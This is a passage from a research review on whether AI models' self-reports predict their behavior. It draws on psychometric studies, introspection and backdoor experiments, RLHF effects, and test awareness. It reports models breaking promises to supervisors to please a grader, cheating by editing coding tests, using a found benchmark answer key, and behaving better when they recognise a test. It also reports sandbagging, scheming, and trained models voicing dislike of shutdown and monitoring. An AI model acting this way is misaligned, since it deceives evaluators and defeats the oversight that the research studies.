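This makes ignorance more likely than concealment, but doesn't prove it. A model could omit the embarrassing item from its count, just as it does from a direct answer, and the experiment would find nothing even if the model had the information. Some other methods worked in isolated cases. When the researchers asked about forbidden tools in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave answers with a correlation of about 0.47. The same wording produced flat denials or noise from the other models they tried.

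The models did withhold information when describing themselves, but it seems to have been general knowledge about AI assistants. In 27% of paired questions, the smaller models answered exactly 0 for themselves and more than 0 for a generic agent, while the reverse happened in only 3%. If a model gave a lower answer for itself because it was better behaved, the gap between its two answers should have been widest where it behaved better than other models. Blandfort and Pawar found no such relationship.

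When asked how often "you" would give in, a model may also state a rule, such as "I would not", instead of estimating a frequency. People do this too. Someone who has just quit smoking may answer "none" when asked how many cigarettes they will have next month, and mean it as a resolution. An evaluator who needs a forecast is safer asking about AI agents in general, though the answer will not show how one model differs from another.

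### Comparing models by questionnaire

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model could tell in which situations it would behave worse. Someone choosing between two models instead wants to know which is more cautious or more willing to challenge a user. Psychologists use questionnaires to compare people this way, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models for years. When the answers failed to predict the models' behavior, one possible reason was that the questionnaires described human traits that models lack.

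Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that explanation by writing 300 items about habits that language models do have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the same models' responses to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of those responses on the same traits.

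The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so poor measurement of behavior cannot explain the low figure. People saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own scores for guardedness correlated slightly negatively with people's ratings (−0.14). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

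Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. That result is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, and models that described themselves as wordy did not clearly write longer answers. The models were extremely consistent from one round of questions to the next, so an evaluator cannot assume that a consistent answer is accurate.

Contreras also found that models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the self-descriptions against AI judges alone would conclude that they were fairly accurate. This is one result out of several, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the two correlations is weak. But AI judges may share the models' standards for a good assistant.

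In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questions and behavior more closely. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires as general advice, such as recommending that an angry person try to see the other side. They turned each statement into realistic dilemmas in which a user must choose whether to follow that advice. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each dilemma tested the statement it was based on.

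All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. For this comparison, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which their human participants disagreed, so that models would not choose an option just because it was obviously right.

The mismatch is less stark than it sounds, because a low rating on a seven-point scale does not mean a model will recommend the bold option in any particular share of dilemmas. A cautious adviser might still recommend it most of the time if the dilemmas made it attractive. Comparing models gives better evidence, since a model that rates itself as more impulsive than another should also give more impulsive advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that self-ratings often did not predict how the models' advice ranked.

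*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard human questionnaires and tested whether the traits measured predicted behavior such as risk-taking and sycophancy in the direction found in people. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

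They also instructed models to adopt a personality. A model told to be agreeable described itself as much more agreeable, but its sycophancy hardly changed. A company could therefore use a line of instructions to change how its product describes itself while barely changing how it behaves. The comparison with people is a weaker test, because a trait could reliably predict a model's behavior but in a direction not seen in humans.

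### Specific intentions predict better than broad traits

Even in people, broad traits predict single actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions about a particular act predict it better, with a correlation of around 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore repeated the comparison with questions about specific intentions, such as whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it sees itself as cautious.

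The researchers tested 11 models, varying the instructions and settings to get about 54 observations of each model in each task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions and attitudes predicted their behavior about as well as people's do. The average correlation was 0.40 in the tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which here means matching stated confidence to accuracy. For broad personality traits, the correlation was at most 0.07 in the same three tasks.

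Much of this success depended on the model still having its own answers in view. Kocielnik and colleagues ran the questions and the task again in separate conversations, with the same settings but no record of what the model had said:

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
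| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar self-reports in both versions, but their behavior changed. Asking the questions had apparently influenced the behavior that the answers were supposed to predict. A model that has just endorsed standing firm may then stand firm because the endorsement is part of the text it is continuing. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reports a similar effect in models' ratings of states such as happiness. The ratings matched internal measurements taken after the question much better than those taken before it.

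Separate conversations are the fairer test, because an evaluator usually wants to know what a model will do later, with a user who has not asked it about its intentions. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks when the conversations were separate.

Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more implicit bias on a task that measures how strongly a model links social groups with stereotypes. This result is stable, so the self-reports did help predict bias, but an evaluator who took them at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which models were more biased.

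### Evidence that models can know something about themselves

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from models with extra training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict small features of their own answers, such as the second letter of a reply or whether it would favor long-term gain. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model had no information about itself beyond those examples, the second should have predicted the first's behavior just as well.

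On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched its new behavior better than its old behavior, even though it had seen no examples of the new predictions.

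*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to such comparisons. Two models trained on different data differ in many ways, and those differences might let one predict itself better without any introspection. Binder and colleagues partly met this objection by having each model in a pair predict the other, which rules out one model being the better predictor overall as the explanation.

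A model could still have an advantage because it processes a question the same way when predicting its answer as when answering. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this when they asked models to predict how other, named models would score on factual questions. The predictions matched the predicting model's own scores better than those of the model it was asked about. Binder and colleagues suggest that self-prediction works in something like this way: the model internally runs through its likely answer, then reports the feature it was asked to predict. This gives a model information that outsiders lack, whether or not it counts as introspection.

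The ability was narrow. Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when challenged, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this for Llama.

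In 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues found that language models could describe behaviors they had learned in training without being directly trained to describe them. They trained GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in economic decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk. When they asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold" and "reckless". It also rated itself as more risk-seeking than the original GPT-4o, while a version trained on cautious choices rated itself lower. Another version, trained to write code with security flaws, reported that its code was insecure.

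General knowledge about AI assistants cannot explain these results, because all the versions started from the same model but answered the same questions differently. The researchers also trained a model to have one attitude to risk as an assistant and other attitudes when playing characters such as a family doctor, and it described each attitude without mixing them up. This counts against a simpler explanation than self-knowledge, which is that training on risky choices makes a model favor anything to do with risk, including risky words to describe itself. A general preference like that would not produce a separate description for each character.

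Betley and colleagues found limits that matter for safety. On some questions, the models' answers were noisy and only slightly better than those of comparison models. They also gave some models a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior when a trigger appears. These models had some ability to report, in multiple-choice questions, that their behavior depended on a trigger, but without special training they could not state the trigger in their own words. An evaluator who did not already suspect the trigger would have learned little from their answers.

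### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict one short answer, which a model can partly work out while making the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would give in over many questions, a rate it can't work out from any single answer. They suggest that this is why training can connect what a model says about itself to its next reply but not to its general habits. The failures on long responses and on sycophancy in the earlier study fit this explanation.

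Betley and colleagues asked models about a habit that training had made strong and uniform. A model that takes the risky option in almost every situation has only one simple fact to report. Ordinary models have many weaker tendencies that vary with the situation, and Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could rank situations by those tendencies. A model might correctly describe itself as reckless but be unable to say whether it is more reckless with loans or with job offers.

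Another difference is that Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after training models on their own behavior, which developers don't normally do. Using similar training, Blandfort and Pawar taught four models to predict the habits it covered. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, the correlation rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior. The training also changed the models' behavior, so a model could end up describing an earlier version of itself, and a developer using this method would have to measure the model again afterward.

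These explanations do not account for every result. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, stated attitudes to honesty still predicted behavior in separate conversations, though nobody had trained the models for it. Llama 3.3 70B kept a correlation of 0.66 across the tasks in that setting, yet it answered 0% for every subject in Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test. The correlation may have arisen because Kocielnik and colleagues used matching instructions and settings in both conversations, which could have influenced the model's statements and behavior in the same way. The two would then agree even if the model had no knowledge of itself.

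The studies with positive results also lack the control that most weakened the others. If Betley and colleagues' risk-trained model also described AI assistants in general as reckless, its description of itself would be less impressive. Asking models about AI assistants in general could also show whether the honesty result depends on anything specific to each model. Until researchers have tried this, an evaluator has reason to trust a self-report only if someone has compared the same model's answers to the same kind of question with its behavior in separate conversations.

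### Stated reasons

A model's explanation of a choice it has just made is also a self-report, and it may seem more trustworthy than a forecast because the choice is visible in the conversation. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested such explanations with four models (GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could inspect safety evidence first, sometimes at a cost, or deploy without inspecting it.

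When a safety report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of cases and o3 in 48%, but the models' explanations were nearly all alike. An automated classifier labeled at least 92% of each model's reasons for inspecting as a weighing of expected gains and losses. The true figure may be lower, because the classifier's rules favored that label whenever an explanation compared numbers. Still, someone who read only the explanations would have had trouble telling which model inspected more often.

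Tafveez then took cases in which the model had skipped the inspection and reran them, changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Some explanations matched the models' behavior well. The models almost always mentioned the cost of inspecting, and removing that cost changed the decision in at least 91% of these cases.

Other explanations left out information that changed the model's decision, or mentioned information that usually didn't change it. Suggesting that a named safety report might exist, instead of offering many background records, changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the possible report. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a safety problem to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the probability in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

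These percentages come from cases chosen because a change could matter, so they don't show how often the same factors drive decisions in general. A number is also easier to mention than a difference in presentation, and a model that sees only one version of a scenario can't tell what the researcher altered. The omission isn't necessarily dishonest, but it misleads the evaluator about what would change the model's decision. To find out whether a stated reason affected a decision, an evaluator has to change that factor and see whether the decision changes.

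## Does training for approval change what models say about themselves?

Models tend to describe themselves favorably, and their descriptions mostly predict their behavior poorly. Training probably contributes to both, since graders often score self-descriptions they can't check.

### How words and conduct drift apart

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a trait more common in a model's answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They were mainly interested in sycophancy, but their proof covers any trait that can be measured in an answer, including whether it reassures the reader. Roughly, a trait spreads if answers that have it tend to score higher than the model's other answers. In the simplest case, every answer with the trait scores d points more than every answer without it. The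 result is then

odds after training = odds before training × e^(kd)

where the odds are those of an answer having the trait, e is about 2.718, and k is how strongly the developer pushes the model toward high scores. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, but nothing in it depends on whether the answers are true.

Suppose that in 20% of its tasks, a model falsely tells the user it has checked its work. When someone asks whether it ever does this, it replies "Never" 40% of the time and "Sometimes" otherwise. Graders give "Never" one more point than "Sometimes" because it sounds more trustworthy. When they grade the tasks, they see only the finished work, so they can't tell whether the model checked it.

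| Strength of training (k) | Answers of "Never" | Tasks with a false claim, if such claims earn nothing extra | Tasks with a false claim, if such claims earn 0.2 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| 3 | 93% | 20% | 31% |

The last column covers the case in which claiming to have done a check makes the work look more thorough. In that case, the model denies the habit more often while the habit gets worse.

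The formula treats each prompt separately, but in real training the same weights produce both the answers about checking and the work itself. Rewarding "Never" might therefore make the model somewhat more careful, or it might make false assurances more common in general.

A company can also get more denials without changing the model. Software can draw four answers from the model and show the user only the one with the highest score. If denials score highest, a model that says "Never" 40% of the time will appear to say it 87% of the time, because only 13% of sets of four answers contain no denial.

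Shapira and colleagues' proof doesn't show that graders prefer reassuring self-descriptions. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) describes two ways that graders' scores could favor one kind of self-description. A developer may deliberately reward answers it believes to be right, such as a denial of consciousness. It may also favor an answer by accident, for instance by training a romantic chatbot to appeal to users who like to hear that it has emotions. The approved answer therefore depends on the audience and isn't always modest.

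### Personality surveys

On questionnaires, people often describe themselves in ways their audience would approve of. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that are now several generations old. The researchers gave the models a 100-question survey of the "Big Five" personality traits and varied how many questions a model saw at once.

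GPT-4's average score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 on a five-point scale when it was given one question at a time to 2.02 when it was given twenty at a time. Its scores for the four traits that people generally admire, such as conscientiousness, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

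This probably happens because a batch of questions reveals what kind of test it is. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions at once. A tendency to agree with statements may explain part of the effect, since rewording all the questions in the negative roughly halved its size.

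Salecha and colleagues showed experimentally that the test's format changes the answers, but they did not test whether approval training causes the bias. The training text presumably includes people's flattering survey answers about themselves, and a model could reproduce the bias from those alone. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta trained on human feedback, changed its answers by only 0.18 standard deviations when it was given ten questions at a time instead of one, the smallest change of any model in that comparison. Approval training therefore doesn't always produce a large bias of this kind. Han and colleagues later compared models at different stages of training and found that trained models described themselves in more socially desirable terms. That result is more consistent with an effect of training, but a stage of training changes many things besides the reward for approval.

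### The same models before and after post-training

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions, using a questionnaire with two scales, each scored from 0 to 1. The first covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, with statements such as "even little things can make me happy." The second covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and questionable ambitions such as gaining power.

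Warmth scores were higher after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose for all 11 developers. Distress scores rose by only 0.04 on average, but some individual models changed a lot. The score of one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while the score of a similar model from the previous generation rose. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that nearly all developers train in a warm persona, but each makes its own choice about which unsettling statements a model may make about itself. If all developers had rewarded reassurance in the same way, admissions of distress should have become rarer in almost all models.

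They also asked models to answer as a typical person would. In a first round with 41 AI assistants, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low scorers could produce statements of distress but did not apply them to themselves. A model that felt no distress should also give different answers for a person, so this isn't evidence that they were hiding anything.

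The before-and-after comparison is close to a test of cause, because it matches each post-trained model with its own base model. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge one important flaw, which is that the two were tested in different formats. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers gave them a plain prompt and forced them to answer with a number from the scale, while the post-trained models answered in a chat. The rise in warmth could therefore come partly from the change in format. A greater tendency to agree with statements probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have raised distress scores by a similar amount, unless training against admissions of distress cancelled that increase.

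Plisiecki and colleagues' other main finding is consistent with an effect of training but doesn't establish one. Among post-trained models, larger ones had lower distress scores (a correlation of −0.42), while among base models size had little relation to the scores (0.11). This may be because developers set stricter limits on what their most capable models say about themselves. But the comparison involves different models, and the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

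The developer of the OLMo models releases a version from each stage of post-training. In these models, the large changes in distress scores came during supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, and later stages, including reinforcement learning, only refined the scores. So the approval of the people who choose the examples may affect these answers more than the later scoring of the model's own outputs.

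The clearest evidence that training changes how models describe themselves comes from experiments in which researchers choose the training text. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarizes one by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a desire for autonomy, although none of these appeared explicitly in the text. Earlier, Betley and colleagues similarly changed how a model described itself by training it on risky choices. Neither experiment used approval as the reward, so they show that training can change self-descriptions but not how often ordinary approval training does so.

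### A promise that depends on the grader

Training can also affect whether a statement about the model's intentions turns out to be true. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and these versions had received no safety training. A model that wants to please its grader is hard to tell from one that wants to do what its developer intends, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intends. The researchers separated the two as follows:

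1. They made two copies of one version of the model.
2. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. According to these, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. They trained the second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

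The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

In the task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing the job, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

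The promise is a self-report about what the model intends to do. The late version made the promise in both conditions, but kept it 91% of the time in one and 13% in the other. An evaluator who read only the promise could not have told which condition it came from.

Højmark and colleagues ran a larger test with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties in conflict, the results changed comparatively little, which counts against the possibility that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

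Within each version, the documents caused the difference in results, because the two copies differed only in what the researchers had trained them to believe. Reinforcement learning probably caused the change from early to late versions, since it happened in between. But this was a single training run, with no parallel run that used a different reward, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible. Most of the tasks were also short coding problems, and the results provide little evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released.

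A comparison of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, before and after training supports the same explanation. The nonprofit Redwood Research had trained them with rewards for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15 after training.

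### Reports of feelings

Researchers can check whether a model keeps a promise by watching what it does next, but nobody has a comparable check for the statement "I am afraid." In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death." Lemoine believed the model was sentient, or capable of feeling. Google called the claim unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

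A system that learns from human text can reproduce the behavior that persuades people of sentience, whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem (Birch and Andrews, 2024, *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*; also published in full by York University's YFile, 2023). Human writing contains many descriptions of fear, along with readers' reactions that show which ones people find believable. A model trained to continue such text should produce convincing descriptions of fear even if it feels no fear.

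Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive. Birch and Andrews add that training for approval could make gaming worse. If a developer trains a system to maximize user satisfaction, and users are happier with a companion they believe is sentient, the system may learn to claim feelings because those claims raise its score.

The argument shows that LaMDA's words are weak evidence of feeling, not that LaMDA felt nothing. Animal behavior is better evidence because an octopus that nurses a wound, for example, has not read about which behavior humans associate with pain.

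Birch and Andrews want tests that look at how a system computes instead of what it says or does. They concede that no current theory of consciousness is ready to supply such tests, because all the leading theories rest on evidence from humans. They suggest studying many distantly related animals to find which features sentience always requires. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a commentary on their essay, objects that they don't sufficiently address the difference between carbon and silicon. A feature shared by every sentient animal might be essential to sentience, or it might just be something living things have in common.

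### Can training make such reports informative?

Perez and Long agree that language models' current statements about their feelings are worthless as evidence, but they think different training might help. They propose first training a model to correctly answer questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it can accept images or how accurately it answers questions on some topic. Researchers would then test it on kinds of questions about itself that it had not seen in training and, if it did well, ask about pain, desires and consciousness. They hope the model would have learned a general habit of consulting its own internal states.

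To test whether training a model to answer questions about itself changes how often it claims to feel pain, Perez and Long would train a second model on similar questions about the world. For example, the first might learn to state its own accuracy on a mathematics exam, and the second the average accuracy of people who take it. Both models would have read the same human writing about pain. Suppose the first model claims to feel pain in 50% of its answers and the second in 20%. The odds of a claim are 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, a ratio of 4, so the training in self-knowledge has quadrupled the odds. Perez and Long would count that as some evidence of pain, and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it. The ratio is not the probability that the model feels pain.

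Developers could try to remove the influences that make current self-reports so unreliable. They could filter out training text about feelings or label it as potentially distorting, and drop human feedback that rewards or penalizes claims about consciousness. Researchers would then check whether the model's answers stayed consistent across different wordings and matched plausible internal states.

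There are several objections, many of which Perez and Long raise themselves:

- **The training may not carry over.** A model could learn to report its accuracy and still answer questions about pain by copying human writing. Blandfort and Pawar later found that training models to predict some of their own habits did not help much with other kinds of behavior.
- **The training may alter what it is meant to reveal.** On some theories, consciousness consists partly in representing one's own states, so training a model to do that might create consciousness. A positive report would then say little about the original model. A negative report would still be informative about it, because this effect could only make consciousness more likely.
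- **Filtering is costly and incomplete.** Feelings come up in a large share of human writing. A model that had never read about them might not understand the question, and would be less useful to customers.
- **A model may have something to gain.** If a claim of sadness persuades people to help with a task, training that rewards success at the task can reinforce the claim.
- **Some people will reject any result.** Anyone who believes that only living organisms can be conscious will treat a positive report as a mistake, however good the training.

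Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate four states, including happiness and focus, and compared the ratings with internal measurements of the same states. A rating was more closely related to the state it was supposed to describe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Models with 27 billion parameters did no better than models with 1 billion. None of these models had received the training that Perez and Long propose, so the result casts doubt on today's self-reports more than on their plan.

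Perez and Long said in 2023 that they were not confident the plan would work. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, Long argued in 2025 that people should be skeptical of models' self-reports but still ask for them, partly because the answers may become more meaningful as models improve.

### Why trained denials are weak evidence too

Suppose a developer trains a model until it answers "I have no feelings" 99% of the time, and the training would have had the same result whether or not the model had feelings. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. The same would be true if the developer had trained the model to claim feelings in the same way. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model had feelings should still think so after hearing either answer.

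This is easy to miss because a denial sounds sober and agrees with what many people already think. Plisiecki and colleagues apply the same rule to their questionnaire and don't treat a distress score, high or low, as evidence about whether a model suffers.

A model's professed uncertainty about whether it is conscious should be discounted too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic intends its models to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that the document acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status." A Claude model that says it doesn't know whether it is conscious may therefore be repeating its developer's position. That position may be reasonable, but the model's agreement adds little support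 for it.

An answer that goes against a model's training should in principle be more informative, much as an admission is more informative when it harms whoever makes it. But a prompt can also produce such answers. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which two older Claude models reported experience in 0–2% of ordinary conversations, but in 100% of those that began by directing the model's attention to itself. The answers alone don't show whether this opening revealed something that training had suppressed or led the models to produce the kind of writing in which people describe their awareness.

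Birch and Andrews imagine a model that says it is suffering without being asked about its feelings. A user requests an advertisement for a soldering iron, and the model refuses, says it is anxious and miserable, and begs the user to recognize it as a person. Birch and Andrews would still suspect gaming, because their essay, which includes that speech, would soon be in the training data.

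## Is behavior harder to fake than words?

It often makes sense to judge an interested party by what it does rather than what it says, because acting well tends to be harder than claiming to. But behavior is no stronger as evidence than a statement if a party without the claimed quality would probably have behaved the same way. For example, a factory that runs its filters only on the day of the audit really is clean that day, but the audit doesn't show whether it is clean on other days. Behavior tends to be poor evidence when the party knows that someone is watching, when behaving well is very easy for it, or when it can choose which of its acts the evaluator sees.

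### Models that recognize a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so. Test questions are often tidier or stranger than ordinary requests, and a model can notice the difference. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model challenged its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models.

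When a model says it is being tested, that is also a self-report. Training could make models say this less often without changing how they behave in tests, and researchers have found internal signs that models recognized tests without saying so. Counting these remarks therefore probably underestimates how often models recognize tests.

A test can still be useful when the model recognizes it. Learner drivers always know when they are taking a driving test, and examiners still learn something about how they drive. The evaluator needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test.

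### The gap between tests and ordinary use

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, gave this change a name and a definition:

Evaluation Differential = rate of a behavior under test − rate of the same behavior in ordinary use

In their illustrative case, a model schemes, or covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve, in 5% of test runs. This seems to support the safety claim that it schemes in at most 10% of ordinary use. But suppose other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, meaning that the model schemes 20 points more often in use than under test. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%. Any gap of more than 5 points would make the claim false.

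The numbers are invented, and Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure any model's differential. They suggest dividing the gap by the spread of the scores so that evaluators can compare different behaviors. Here the result is about −0.58, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect.

An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently when a run looks like a test, however many runs the average includes. Suppose half the runs in an evaluation look like tests and half look like ordinary work. Model A never misbehaves in the runs that look like tests but misbehaves in 30% of the others. Model B misbehaves in 15% of both. Both models average 15%, although A's rate is 30 points lower in runs that look like tests and B's is the same in both. Reporting the two rates separately would show this difference, but many safety tests contain only runs that look like tests.

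A large difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use weakens some claims more than others. If a model causes harm in a test, it is capable of causing that harm, whatever it does elsewhere. A claim about how often it does so is less secure. The least secure claim is that some harmful behavior stays below a limit, because a model that behaves better in tests can pass and then exceed the limit in use. An evaluator should therefore usually give more weight to bad behavior in a test than to good behavior, for much the same reason that an admission is stronger evidence than a reassurance.

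To measure the differential, an evaluator has to run the same task under realistic conditions, and someone has to decide which conditions count as realistic. A developer that decided alone could choose conditions that suited it, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to challenge the decision. Some tasks, such as competition benchmarks, may have no realistic version.

A model's behavior in tests can also differ from its behavior in ordinary conversation without the model detecting the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which measured sycophancy differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test that used only one phrasing would misjudge how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

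### The model that found the answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well a model can research difficult questions on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that the questions were oddly specific and combined many conditions, as benchmark questions often do. The model guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes two such cases in the benchmark, which has 1,266 answers.

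An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have counted them as successful research. The answers were correct but did not demonstrate the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The effect on the model's overall score was small. Anthropic later improved its method of detecting unintended solutions, which don't necessarily involve recognizing the test, and found three more in its best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic found 11 in a version with several agents working together. When it removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right.

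BrowseComp measures ability, so recognizing it made the model look more capable than it was. A model that recognizes a safety test could look better behaved than it is.

### Removing the suspicion

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to scheme. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, the models then took fewer covert actions in tests, but they also showed more awareness of their situation. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

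The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning, as one of them explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In one experiment, they removed a mention of a test from the reasoning, and covert behavior increased. In the other, they inserted reasoning that mentioned a test, taken from another transcript, into reasoning that did not, and covert behavior decreased.

This is good evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the situation the same. But the effect was only partial, and the researchers do not fully know why. The experiments also do not show how often the models would act covertly in ordinary use. The scenarios are still artificial after the model's suspicion is deleted, and they may encourage covert action in ways that real work does not.

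A model can also recognize a test but misunderstand its purpose. Forkast reports that Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. When the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test measured in around 70% of samples, and its tactics did not work. A model's awareness that it is being tested can therefore make a result less reliable without making the model look better.

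### Robots in hazardous scenes

*SayDo* (Alt, November 2026) tested six models on eleven robot tasks. In each task, following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, an operator tells the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents. The models faced the same tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

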